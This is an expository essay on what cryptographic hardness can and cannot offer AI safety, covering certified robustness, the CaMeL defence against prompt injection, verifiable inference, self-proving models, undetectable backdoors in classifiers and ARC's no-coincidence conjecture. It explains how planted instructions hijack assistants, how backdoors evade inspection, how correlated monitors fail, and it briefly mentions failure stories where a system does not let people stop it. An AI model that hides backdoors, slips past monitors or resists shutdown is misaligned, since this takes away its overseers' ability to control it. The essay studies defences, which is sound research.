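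Cryptographic software has a mathematical specification, and programmers can prove that the code matches it. A network that recognises cats has no such specification, because nobody has a formula for which images show cats. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that other AI systems will translate what networks have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may not need to understand the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a short checker can reject every illegal move, even from a chess program that nobody understands. This works only where people can write down the rules, which they cannot yet do for giving good advice.

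Recovering from a failure also works differently for AI than for cryptography. If somebody breaks a signature scheme, its users can switch to another and protect future signatures. A company can likewise withdraw a faulty model, but not once copies of its weights are public. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that outsiders leaked the weights of a Meta language model within a week of the company sharing them with researchers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup controller, because switching off the software that drives a moving car would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for only a limited time, after which it stops unless it passes verification again. These measures depend on the system letting people stop it, which Christiano's failure stories call into question.

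### One in a million, a million times

Designers can make a cipher's failure probability so small that repetition hardly matters. AI developers have no comparable way to do this. If a system fails on one query in a million, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

If each attempt to break a cipher succeeds with probability 2^−128, an attacker who makes 2^40 attempts (about a trillion) succeeds with probability at most 2^−88, or about 3 in 10^27.

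Suppose a company answers a billion queries a day and wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any failure in a year. The failure rate must then be below about 3 in 10^14. To be 95 per cent confident of this from testing alone, the company would need about 10^14 independent tests without a failure, which would take 300 years at a billion tests a day.

Even that would not be enough against an attacker, who could reuse a single failing input as soon as it worked.

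A safety guarantee proved about a model of the world also weakens as the system takes more steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the proof guarantees only a 37 per cent chance that the system stays safe for a million steps, which is less than 12 days. This is a lower bound, so the system might be much safer.

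Adding independent safeguards would reduce the failure rate quickly. If each of 20 monitors missed 1 per cent of harmful outputs, and their mistakes were independent, all 20 would miss an output with probability 10^−40, which is below 2^−128. But monitors trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. If one harmful output in 1,000 gets past all of them for the same reason, adding more can't reduce the rate below one in 1,000. Cryptographers can strengthen a weak one-way function by evaluating it on many inputs because they draw the inputs independently, but nobody knows how to produce neural networks whose mistakes are independent in this way.

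### A certificate for small changes

Some guarantees about neural networks hold against every adversary, even one with unlimited computing power. The best-known example concerns image classifiers. An attacker can often fool a classifier by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice, for example making it mistake a dog for a truck. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that adding random noise can rule out such attacks up to a certain size.

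Their method takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in many copies of x, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose there are only two labels, and f labels a noisy copy "dog" with probability p. An attacker moves the image a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. How large can d be before "dog" loses its majority?

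The proof considers the classifier that would be worst for the defender:

1. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d in one direction. The worst classifier says "dog" on a set of points that makes up a fraction p of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one.
2. How much likelier a point is under the original cloud than under the shifted one depends only on its position along the direction of the shift. The worst classifier therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and says "dog" on the side the attacker is moving away from.
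3. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Since "dog" has probability p in the original cloud, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image.
4. After the shift, the probability of "dog" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

No attack smaller than that radius can change g's answer. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. A shift of 1 would leave "dog" with at least 63 per cent of the votes, while a shift of 1.2 could reduce it to 47 per cent. With more labels, if the runner-up has probability at most q, the radius is

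R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and q alone.

The theorem uses no hardness assumption and works for any f, including a huge network that nobody understands, but it covers only small changes. If every number in the image runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. A change of the same size spread evenly over a typical 224 by 224 colour image would alter each number by less than one level. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that it is right, so Cohen and colleagues counted how many images in the large ImageNet collection their classifiers labelled correctly with a certificate of a given radius.

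| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The defender could instead keep the noise fixed and try to show that p is closer to 1, but this soon takes too much computation. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Doubling that radius would take about 5 billion times as many copies. The defender therefore lacks the advantage that a longer key gives in cryptography, where a little extra work for the defender means vastly more for the attacker.

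It is also unclear how to apply this to language. Adding "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, and an attacker who writes a whole prompt doesn't have to stay close to any harmless one.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach is to assume that attackers may fool the model and to limit what happens when they do. AI assistants that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a design called CaMeL that prevents many such attacks without making the model harder to fool.

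Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has planted text in the meeting notes. In an ordinary assistant, the same model reads the notes and decides what to do next, so it may follow the attacker's instructions. CaMeL divides the work:

- A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, and sends the document.
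- A reading model extracts the address and the name from the notes. It can't use any tools, so the planted text can't add a step to the program.
- An ordinary piece of software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.

The attacker may still trick the reading model into returning the wrong address, so the software checks a policy before sending anything. A policy might, for example, allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the policy forbids the action, the software blocks it or asks the user. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test for AI assistants, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the protection.

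This comes closer to a cryptographic guarantee than most AI safeguards do. It covers any text an attacker could plant, and it would hold even if the attacker completely controlled the model that reads it. It depends on correct software and suitable policies, both of which people can examine without understanding a neural network. But it only limits actions, so an attacker can still make the assistant give a false summary of an email. Users who get too many approval requests may also start accepting them without reading them.

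CaMeL has side channels. If a program visits a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, although the program never sent it. The design also does not make the planning model trustworthy. A malicious planning model could still write any harmful program that the policies allow.

### Certificates for larger systems

Proofs can also cover physical systems, provided that people can describe them well enough. Suppose a drone's controller removes at least a fifth of any deviation from its route every second, and wind then pushes the drone by at most 1 metre. A drone that starts within 5 metres of its route will stay within 5 metres forever, because even from 5 metres away, it will be at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 metres away a second later. The proof covers every sequence of gusts, however long, including one chosen by an adversary.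 If the wind can push the drone by 1.1 metres, though, the deviation can grow to almost 5.5 metres. The proof is still valid, but its description of the wind was wrong. If a neural network steers the drone, somebody must also prove that the network removes at least a fifth of the deviation in every situation.

Dalrymple has tried to extend such methods at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the same abilities soon. It turned to building better verification tools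 instead, with a formally verified firewall as a possible early demonstration. By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before (*Safeguarded AI*).

Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to find, so that trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Sceptics doubt these parts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), points out that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within them. They see a greater difficulty in facts that physics alone doesn't provide, such as which molecules are toxic to people.

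They also answer critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it can predict the results, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a certificate has to cover every plan. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, much as cryptographers cover every efficient adversary. If the range is too narrow, the proof may miss what somebody actually does, but if it includes everything a person might do after reading an email, hardly any email will be provably safe.

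A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to instead estimate the probability of catastrophe from a network's weights. Detecting a failure rate of 3 in 10^14 by testing would take an impractical number of samples, whereas analysing the weights might not require observing a single failure. For simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

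The difficulty resembles the gap between average-case and worst-case hardness. ARC's method works well on average over random weights, but training produces weights that are far from random. The researchers hope to record the structure that training adds and give it to the estimator, partly because a finished network could in principle hide its structure from any efficient analysis. They don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step. The result would also be an estimate rather than a proven bound, because it would rely on unproven assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent when there is no known reason to link them.

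### Could an assumption about behaviour replace a hardness assumption?

Cryptographers build on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard, and perhaps AI researchers could work in a similar way without a complete theory of neural networks. A 2025 essay, *A perspective on AI safety*, suggests starting with researchers' most stable observations about large models and stating them as explicit assumptions. Researchers would then define what an attacker can do, design defences that are secure if the assumptions are true, and try to break the assumptions directly. If a defence failed, they could tell whether the fault was in its design or in the assumption behind it. Over time they could replace the assumptions with simpler and better-supported ones.

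For example, researchers can often find a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies a particular kind of request. They might assume that a certain pattern appears whenever a prompt gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A filter that blocks the answer whenever the pattern appears would then be secure. An attacker could refute the assumption by publishing one prompt that gets past the filter. By Naor's standard, this is a better assumption than knowledge of exponent, which nobody knows how to refute.

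The assumption about the pattern does less well on Goldwasser and Kalai's test, that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports. It comes close to restating that the filter works, like Alice's claim that her signatures are secure because nobody can forge them. It would be more useful if a dozen defences relied on it, because attackers could then concentrate on one question, as they do with factoring.

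Broader regularities are more independent, but they usually describe averages. Scaling laws, for example, predict how a model's average error falls as developers add data and computing power, and they hold across many models. Suppose a model reveals a password on one prompt in a billion, and each such failure adds 10 to the error on that prompt. The average error rises by only 10^−8, which is far too little to notice in a scaling law, but an attacker cares only about the prompt that reveals the password.

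Researchers also have little time to test assumptions about a particular model. Many of the submissions to NIST's competition were broken in the first year or so of public attack, but developers may replace a language model within months, before an assumption about it has had even that much testing. They may also respond to a successful attack by retraining the model, which fixes the known weakness but creates a new network. Researchers would then have to test the assumption again, and could rely on the earlier failed attacks only if they had reason to think the new network shared the old one's strengths.

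## Does computational hardness help or hinder the certification of AI?

AI researchers can borrow hardness assumptions that cryptographers have already tested instead of making new ones about each network. This has produced guarantees for a few narrow purposes. But a hard problem obstructs everyone who lacks the key, and sometimes the attacker has the key and the inspector doesn't.

### Classifiers that only an unlimited attacker can fool

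Randomized smoothing protects against attackers with unlimited computing power, which is more than most cryptography offers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a classifier could withstand larger changes if it had to resist only efficient attackers. In the paper's security game, the attacker receives a random test image and may change a limited number of bits. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the altered image, but loses if the classifier detects the tampering and refuses to answer.

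Researchers have shown that computational hardness can protect classifiers on some tasks if every image carries a digital signature. The classifier rejects any image whose signature is invalid and labels the rest as before. Suppose the original classifier mislabels 2 per cent of ordinary images, but an attacker who changes ten bits can fool it 90 per cent of the time. With signatures, an efficient attacker succeeds hardly more than 2 per cent of the time, even if it can change a fixed fraction of all the bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still succeed 90 per cent of the time by changing the ten bits and forging a new signature.

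The example is artificial because its robustness comes entirely from the signature, and ordinary images of dogs aren't signed. Somebody trustworthy has to sign each image before the attacker can alter it. A camera could sign its photographs, but that wouldn't help against an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographs it. Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier must always answer, but that task is artificial too. They leave open whether hardness can help with practical tasks such as recognising images.

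Vaikuntanathan describes a more natural use in systems that compare images by converting each one into a list of numbers. An attacker may want a harmless picture whose list nearly matches that of a forbidden one. A proposed defence multiplies each list by a random matrix that makes it shorter. If the entries are small whole numbers, finding two different lists with nearly the same result seems to be hard. When the matrix shortens the lists twentyfold, there are pairs whose results are roughly a million times closer than they should be, but the best known efficient method finds pairs only about four or five times closer. Vaikuntanathan says the usual assumptions, even those about lattices, aren't enough here, so the defence relies on a new conjecture. The defence also protects only the random step, so the trained network that makes the lists could still give two unrelated pictures the same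 list.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer who pays for a large model may worry that the server secretly runs a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers how a server could prove that a stated model produced a stated output. The server records every intermediate value in the computation, and the checker reads only parts of this record.

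Such checks can take little computation because most of a network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, and a product is easier to check than to compute. Suppose the server returns C as the product of A and B, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. The customer picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing AB the usual way takes a billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

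This check needs no hardness assumption, but a practical system usually does. For example, the company can publish a hash of the model's weights so that it can't later substitute another model without finding a collision. If the proof must also convince people who weren't there to choose r, the server usually derives r from a hash, as in the Fiat–Shamir method attacked in 2025.

The proof certifies only the computation, so it is just as valid when the right model gives dangerous advice. Proving that a company ran a safety test correctly doesn't solve this either, because the company may have chosen test data that make the model look safer than it is. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that most research has proved facts about the computations in an evaluation, not statistical facts about the model.

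### Models that prove their answers

A model can also prove that its answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a short program that people have written for that task and proved reliable.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1649 and 1717 is 17. It can prove this by adding that

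25 × 1649 − 24 × 1717 = 17.

The verifier checks this equation and that 17 divides both 1649 and 1717. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 17, so no common divisor can be larger than 17.

In general, the verifier may ask the model several rounds of random questions. For every input, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the model has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's program. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption. The model's success rate at proving its answers, however, is only an average over typical inputs. If that rate is 96 per cent and s is one in a billion, about 4 per cent of users get no proof, and the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most one in a billion for any user.

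Amit and colleagues train the model either on examples of successful proofs or by rewarding it when the verifier accepts. The reward method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest starting with examples.

People can write a verifier only if they can define a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that such systems rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies learned ones instead. But a learned verifier is another neural network, and may itself be open to attack. A correct answer can also do harm. In the earlier example, two devices picked the same prime, and the greatest common divisor of their public keys, 1649 and 1717, reveals both private keys.

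### Checking every input

A certificate for a whole network has to cover every input in some class, and checking this is NP-hard in the worst case because networks can represent the formulas in 3-SAT. A typical artificial neuron can compute max(0, z − x − y). If the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 only when x and y are 0 and z is 1, which is the only way to violate the condition "x or y or not z". A network can use one such neuron for each condition and add up the results, so that it outputs 0 exactly when the input satisfies the whole formula. Anyone who could efficiently decide whether such networks ever output 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently.

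Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is also NP-complete for networks of this type with continuous inputs. But they also verified useful properties of real aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. As with Merkle and Hellman's knapsack, the hardest cases may be very different from the ones people meet in practice, and developers can choose networks that are easy to check. NP-hardness doesn't settle whether typical networks are hard to verify.

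Computational hardness suggests that evidence of danger will be easier to present than evidence of safety. One bad input is a short proof that a network breaks a rule. If every network that obeys its rule had a short proof that it does, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Flaws that efficient tests can't detect

A dishonest developer doesn't have to rely on worst-case hardness. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. Whether the bank can detect this backdoor depends on what it can inspect.

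| What the bank can inspect | Which classifiers can hide the flaw | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers to its queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights and training data | Certain simple networks | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case, or the planted clique problem is hard on average |

If the bank can only query the classifier, no efficient test will find even one input on which the flawed version differs from the original. If the bank can see everything, no efficient test can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling a flawed network from an honestly trained one.

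Undetectable flaws limit what a certificate can do. An inspection that passed 99 per cent of robust networks and only 1 per cent of flawed ones would tell them apart with an advantage of 98 percentage points. If the training method allows an undetectable flaw, no efficient inspection can do this. An efficient inspector who passes nearly all the robust networks must also pass nearly all the flawed ones, and one who rejects nearly all the flawed networks must also reject nearly all the robust ones.

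The theorem covers inspectors who receive only the finished network. An honest company could also prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. A dishonest company may need to tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof has to cover those too, or the bank has to supply them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. Such a proof also doesn't help a bank that hired the company for its expertise and can't specify a training procedure itself.

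The 2022 paper didn't show that the key gives its owner much of an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in one of the 2022 paper's two constructions meant to hide a backdoor from inspectors who see the weights, people without the key can efficiently find better attacks than the key provides. In 2025, Vaikuntanathan still listed as an open question whether a classifier could hide a flaw from such inspectors and let only the key's owner use it.

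Bogdanov and colleagues proved this for a different kind of flaw, in networks that start by multiplying their input by a random matrix, as in Vaikuntanathan's defence. The trainer can secretly know how to turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The theorem requires whole-number inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances.

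Hiding this flaw requires no assumption. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no test of any kind can tell flawed networks from honest ones with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that turns a million numbers into 100, this limit is about 1 per cent.

Checking a model's inputs and outputs has limits too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters can't reliably screen some models, though they grant that these models may be contrived.

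### Removing a flaw without finding it

A user can sometimes get safe answers from a flawed model without knowing whether it is flawed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this using random self-reducibility, the property that lets an attacker turn any discrete logarithm problem into a random one.

Suppose the correct answer for two numbers a and b is 3a + 5b modulo 101, and a model gives it for 99 per cent of inputs. An attacker has made the model answer 77 for the input (10, 20), where the correct answer is 29. The user never asks about (10, 20) directly:

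1. The user picks a random input, say (40, 7), and the model answers 54.
2. The user adds the two inputs to get (50, 27), and the model answers 83.
3. The user subtracts 54 from 83 and gets 29.

Each question on its own is uniformly random, so it has only a 1 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. If the user repeats the procedure five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below one in 10,000, whichever input the attacker chose. Randomized smoothing wouldn't give this protection, because it queries only nearby inputs, and the attacker can corrupt all of them.

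Real data are rarely uniform, so Goldwasser and colleagues developed versions of the method for other distributions. These cover tasks where the correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, such as those that a shallow decision tree can solve. The user can directly check everything the method assumes about the model. But the method also depends on the true labels having a suitable pattern, and nobody knows of one for recognising cats or giving good advice. If a task is simple enough, the user might do better to train a new model, so the method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training one.

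Vaikuntanathan thinks a user might be able to learn a language model's answer to a suspicious prompt by asking about unrelated ones. The idea is based on researchers' finding that a model's log-probabilities for what follows a story about a boy who loves frogs are close to a weighted sum of those for what follows several strings of nonsense. This is only a hint so far, because the pattern is approximate and an attacker might corrupt the calculation of the weights.

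### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to use a network's weights to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but this could fail if the network's behaviour had no explanation that a computer could use. In 2023 ARC stated a conjecture meant to capture its belief that such explanations exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

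The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn every string of 3n bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit is "special" if no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about 1,000 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros. The probability that none did would be roughly e^(−2^n), or about 1 in 10^445.

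Some circuits are special for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always some reason that a computer can check. More exactly, it says that a polynomial-time checker V exists, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every special circuit C, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

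The advice only has to identify some structure that most random circuits lack, not prove that the circuit is special. If the conjecture used 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers also think is false.

There is little evidence for the principle. In comments on a copy of the post, *a computational no coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers reported that the small special circuits they had generated all had very obvious structure. They had also proved a similar statement about networks with far more triangles than chance would produce, but they considered this case too simple to be informative. A critic objected that some true statements have no explanation shorter than an enormous calculation. ARC's researchers replied that they claim only that coincidences have reasons when they are too unlikely to expect in even one circuit.

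The post's author acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Refuting it would mean showing that every possible checker fails, so by Naor's standard it is hard to test, like the knowledge-of-exponent assumption. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would have to find the advice for a particular network, and the conjecture doesn't imply that there is an efficient way to do this.

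ARC was nevertheless unusually open that its whole agenda rested partly on the conjecture, and it said that a refutation might lead it to change direction. By early 2025 it hadn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time. *Competing with sampling* reports that later that year ARC refocused on understanding networks' outputs better than is possible with random sampling, and on a new statement of its underlying belief, the matching sampling principle.

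### If the hardness assumptions are false

Hardness assumptions support both the protections and many of the obstacles, so a world without one-way functions would lose some of each.

| Result | If one-way functions don't exist |
|---|---|
| Signed images | Efficient attackers can forge the signatures |
| Published hashes of a model's weights | A company may be able to substitute another model |
| Models that prove their answers | No change |
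| The 2022 flaws hidden from inspectors who see the weights | Efficient tests can detect them |
| The 2026 flaws | Still hidden, but no longer exclusive to the trainer |

Two statistically very different sources can look alike to every efficient algorithm only if one-way functions exist, by the theorem mentioned at the start. Without one-way functions, the 2022 flaws would therefore become detectable. The 2026 flaws still couldn't be identified as planted, because honestly trained networks of that type contain the same weaknesses. An inspector with enough computing power could find the weaknesses in both the honestly and dishonestly trained networks, but couldn't tell which trainer had been dishonest.

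Garg and colleagues proved that if attackers with unlimited computing power can fool a classifier more often than efficient attackers can, and an efficient algorithm can generate examples of the task, then some NP problems must be hard on average. If no NP problem were hard on average, efficient attackers would find harmful changes to images about as often as unlimited ones, but developers could use the same methods to find those changes first.

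If P equalled NP and the algorithms were fast enough to use, an inspector could search every input in a class for a violation. ARC's conjecture would also be true if special circuits are as rare as ARC expects, because the checker could determine on its own whether a circuit was special. But the inspector would need the network's weights. If only a random 128-bit password triggers a flaw, an inspector who can only query the network would have to guess the password, whether or not P equals NP.

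Protections could also disappear while the obstacles remain. In Impagliazzo's Pessiland, for example, signatures don't work, but checking networks could still be hard on average. It is more likely that one assumption fails and the others survive. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would expose flaws that depend on lattices, and inspectors could use it to re-examine every network they had kept. But it would also make every certificate that relied on lattices worthless, and a dishonest developer could base the next flaw on the planted clique problem.
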